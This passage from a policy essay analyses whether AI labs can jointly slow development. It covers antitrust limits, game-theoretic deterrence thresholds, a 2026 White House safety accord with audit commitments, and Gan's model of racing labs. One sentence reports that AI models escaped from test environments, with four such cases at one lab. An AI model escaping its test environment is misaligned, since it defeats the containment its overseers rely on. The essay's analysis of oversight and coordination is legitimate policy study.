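Antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were similarly split. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may prevent authorities from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If that is right, guidance can do little to help a joint slowdown, and Amodei was right that a slowdown needs more help from the government than a conversation about jailbreaks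 does.

### What it costs to be explicit

A lab that silently watches its rivals and adjusts its speed faces little antitrust risk, but the rivals may not know what it regards as a breach or how it would respond. A signed pact with inspections and penalties would make both clear. But Felstead observes that the commitments, notifications, checks and sanctions that make a pause effective also help prove that competitors have agreed to it.

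The law therefore restricts some of the communication that helped people cooperate in experiments. In the 360-condition study, the chance to chat improved the results of punishment more than any other feature did. Labs can still publish their own policies and safety findings, but discussing who has defaulted and how the others should respond would be most useful and also carry the most legal risk.

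The six-lab example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that taking part in an explicit pact costs each lab an expected amount c per round in legal fees and damages, and that the cost stops when the pact collapses. Each lab then earns 0.8 − c while all contribute. A defaulter earns 1.5 − c in the round when it defaults and nothing afterwards, so grim trigger deters it only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.7}{1.5-c}.$$

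With no legal cost (c = 0), the threshold is 0.47, as before. It rises to 0.58 if c is 0.3 and to 0.70 if c is 0.5. Legal risk makes a threat to leave more believable, because leaving avoids the legal cost, but it also makes staying less attractive for the same reason.

Patient labs may not need an explicit pact. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lab needs to be only 10 percent confident that the others will follow grim trigger, and it might become that confident by watching them and reading their policies. If it did sign a pact, it could bear a legal cost of up to about 0.72 a round. With a discount factor of 0.5, a lab needs to be 87.5 percent confident, which probably requires firm promises, but it could bear a legal cost of only 0.1. Labs that expect the race to end soon are in this second position, so the labs with the most to gain from an explicit threat are also the least able to bear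 the lawsuit that might follow.

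## The White House Accord, an agreement without penalties

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed their suit, all four companies they had accused signed a joint safety agreement at the White House, along with Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, is about a page long. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, so the labs faced much less antitrust risk than they would have with a joint pause. It also gives the labs no way to punish a company that violates it.

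### What the six companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
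- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The promise about hacking came after models escaped from test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

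The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that, later, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". No company made its promise conditional on what the others do, so the accord contains no threat of the form "we stop if you stop".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties, supervising agency or certification process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no common auditor or testing method, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting and did not sign.

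On December 3, administration officials and the six companies set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

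Oddly, the companies are due to have auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company can write its own, pay the auditor who checks them, and have its own board review the result. Still, the dates make the accord easier to judge, for example by whether a company has an auditor by the end of the year.

### What a company would lose by quitting

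A company could quit the accord just by announcing it. It would owe nothing and would save the cost of the audits, which is probably well under 1 percent of a lab's revenue, judging by Anthropic's contract with Accenture. It would also get bad publicity and might lose the administration's goodwill. Those consequences are probably enough to keep most signatories in while the audits cost so little, but they would hardly hold a company to a promise that meant losing its lead.

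The other signatories could do little to a lab that left. In the six-lab example, if they meant to continue the agreement, they would have to impose a loss of more than 0.7 a round on that lab. They could stop their own audits, but they would mostly be putting themselves at risk. They could also exclude the lab from their meetings, but it could still follow any standards they published.

Nvidia could do more, because most labs depend on its chips. But the accord doesn't require it to stop supplying any lab, and it would lose sales if it did. Google designs its own chips, so a cutoff would barely affect it. If the other labs asked Nvidia to cut off a rival, they might also face a lawsuit over an illegal boycott.

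The government is better placed to respond, even though it can't enforce the accord itself. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could accuse it of deception. A company that openly quit the accord would avoid that charge, so the law deters secret breaches better than open departures.

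Rivals would struggle to spot a secret breach, because the signatories don't have to publish their audit results.

### Why audits don't slow the race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model of three labs going through a takeoff period and concludes that the labs would still race even if every company kept its promises.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends with a business worth 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3 for commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before its two rivals, which finish at the same time, wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

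Now suppose one lab considers taking a month longer. It would lose about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money would come later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize would fall. In return, safety researchers would have more time to learn before each more dangerous model appeared. But the lab's own work creates only a third of the danger, so its delay removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

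$$V \ \ge\ Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi \ =\ 3(0.0025)+0.075(2)(0.5)\ =\ 0.0825.$$

Here V is how much the total hazard falls if all the labs take a month longer. Each drop of 0.01 makes survival about 1 percent more likely. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay if V were at least 0.0025. A shared delay doesn't change any lab's chance of the prize, and together the labs bear the whole hazard. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the three would together, mostly because delaying alone lowers its chance of the prize.

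Audits can change how much safety a month's delay adds, but not what a lab gains from speed, the right-hand side of the formula. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, which the accord doesn't require, the racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because a delay would remove less danger. The risk of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

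### How strict the common rule has to be

The table compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs. Safety research gets 5 percent of computing power unless stated otherwise.

| Arrangement | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing with 25% spent on safety | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
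| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the labs also spent 25 percent on safety under the rule with no time limit, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. The audits look weak by comparison, but the rule is extremely strict. It cuts capability research to less than an eight-hundredth of its racing level, and takeoff still ends only because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power, so the 0.06 percent left for capability research is more than they had in total at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for that much computing power while models barely improved.

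The 12-month rule is easier to imagine but leaves a risk of 47 percent, not far below the 53.6 percent that labs reach by racing with more safety research. So the comparison in which the accord looks worst assumes that labs are willing to wait nearly six years.

### What one lab achieves by slowing down

Gan also works out what happens if one lab commits to a lower research share and the other two then choose what is best for themselves.

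| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three adopt the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit that only one lab adopts achieves 27 to 30 percent of what it achieves when it binds all three. Even so, when one lab nearly stops, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, close to the 21 points that come from all three labs raising safety research to 25 percent.

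But by Gan's formulas, the lab that nearly stops reduces its chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because it faces less danger and one fewer serious competitor. No company with shareholders would volunteer to let its rivals free ride on this scale.

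Rivals don't always slow down in response, either. In the main example, they don't react to a very small cut by one lab. If the prize were worth less than three times a lab's other business, they would speed up slightly.

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would also fail. Under the common rule with no time limit, each lab's expected payoff is about 1.6, compared with 0.5 in the race. But a lab that broke the rule by raising its research share to 5 percent would get about 2.7 if the others kept to 0.06 percent.

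That last condition matters because the labs in this model choose their research share only once and can't respond to a breach. If they could see a breach and quickly go back to racing, the lab that broke the rule would end up much closer to 0.5 than to 2.7. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep pacing for this reason. Gan acknowledges that labs might behave differently if they could respond to each other, so the model is weak evidence against a speed pledge with good monitoring. It is better evidence about the accord, which contains no promise about speed for rivals to enforce.

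### Publishing every capability finding

If every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, the three would also slow to the pace of the common rule, without being required to.

The labs would then all work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's discoveries would also make every other lab's models more dangerous, so a lab would have to count all the danger its research adds instead of a third of it. If only the advantage of speed were removed and each lab kept its own frontier, research would fall to 0.33 percent and the remaining risk would be 12 percent.

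Real publication would fall well short of this. If a lab published three months late, its head start would still improve its odds against a rival by about 25 percent. A lab could also keep its best findings secret, which would be hard to detect and very profitable. Gan leaves out foreign developers, who could read everything, and counts only the danger of models pursuing the wrong goals. The same publications would also help someone who wanted to misuse a model.

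None of this is an argument against publishing safety findings or audit results. Publishing them would give rivals less help in getting ahead, but it also wouldn't remove the reward for being first.

### Where the numbers fail

Gan takes the length and risk of a full-speed takeoff from a scenario and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to the value that produces that half. The model therefore shows how much speed would have to matter to labs for them to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

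The results are sensitive to how much a month's lead matters. If it mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8 percent on research and the risk would be 49 percent, lower than in the race with 25 percent spent on safety. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95 percent and the risk would be 81 percent.

The model can't explain a race at 50 percent if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month at a stage adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it could.

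The explanation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable to the 11.8 percent threshold, but many researchers may think the risk is lower than this version of the model requires. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the explanation still works, and a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8 percent.

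The assumptions that safety knowledge builds up over time and that the danger ends when takeoff does also favour slowing down. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them. The labs also earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so those that spend 25 percent on safety put all the rest into research. A real lab has to keep its customers, so it would probably speed up less.

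### A first step or a substitute

The best argument for the accord is that somebody other than management will check whether a lab's controls work. Mondaq makes this case, and adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. A board that has a report describing a serious flaw will also find it harder to defend doing nothing if someone sues. Zuckerberg, who had doubted that labs needed to coordinate, called the accord a "significant positive step".

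Audits are also necessary for almost any sanction, because nobody can punish a breach they can't see. But the accord sends the audit reports to each company's own board. For audits to support a withdrawal threat, rivals would have to learn at least whether a lab had passed. For a threat about speed, they would need to know when the lab had started a large training run.

The opposing worry is that the accord takes the place of stronger rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), says the accord apparently went in the other direction, even as calls for regulation grew.

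The administration was trying to override state AI laws long before the companies signed the accord, so the timing doesn't support the claim that the accord caused that effort. *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override them, according to *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The accord may still help the effort, because the administration can now argue that the companies are already policing themselves.

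The state laws at risk are fairly moderate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. Even so, a state can enforce its laws against a company in court, which nobody can do with the accord.

In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) had proposed a much stronger system, in which the government would set binding standards and its own examiners would check every developer. Private auditors would help only once there was an auditing market that companies couldn't capture, and the government would still make the final decision. Under the accord, companies start with private auditors and have no government examiner above them.

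*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model of two companies to show that weak safety rules can even make products less safe. One company builds a general-purpose AI, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. If the law holds only the second company to a low minimum safety standard for the finished product, the first can do less safety work and leave the second to make up the difference. The product can then end up less safe than it would have been without the law.

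This is a poor description of the accord, which has no penalties and covers the companies that build the general-purpose models. Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when the rule applies only to those companies. Their other main result is more relevant. When an enforceable standard of the right strength binds both companies, both can earn more than without it, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other can't free-ride. The accord's signatories don't have that assurance, since any of them can quit without penalty.

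Congress could add a penalty by making the audits compulsory and fining companies that skip them. But unless Congress also limited the labs' speed, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would, each lab in Gan's model would still gain just as much from being first.
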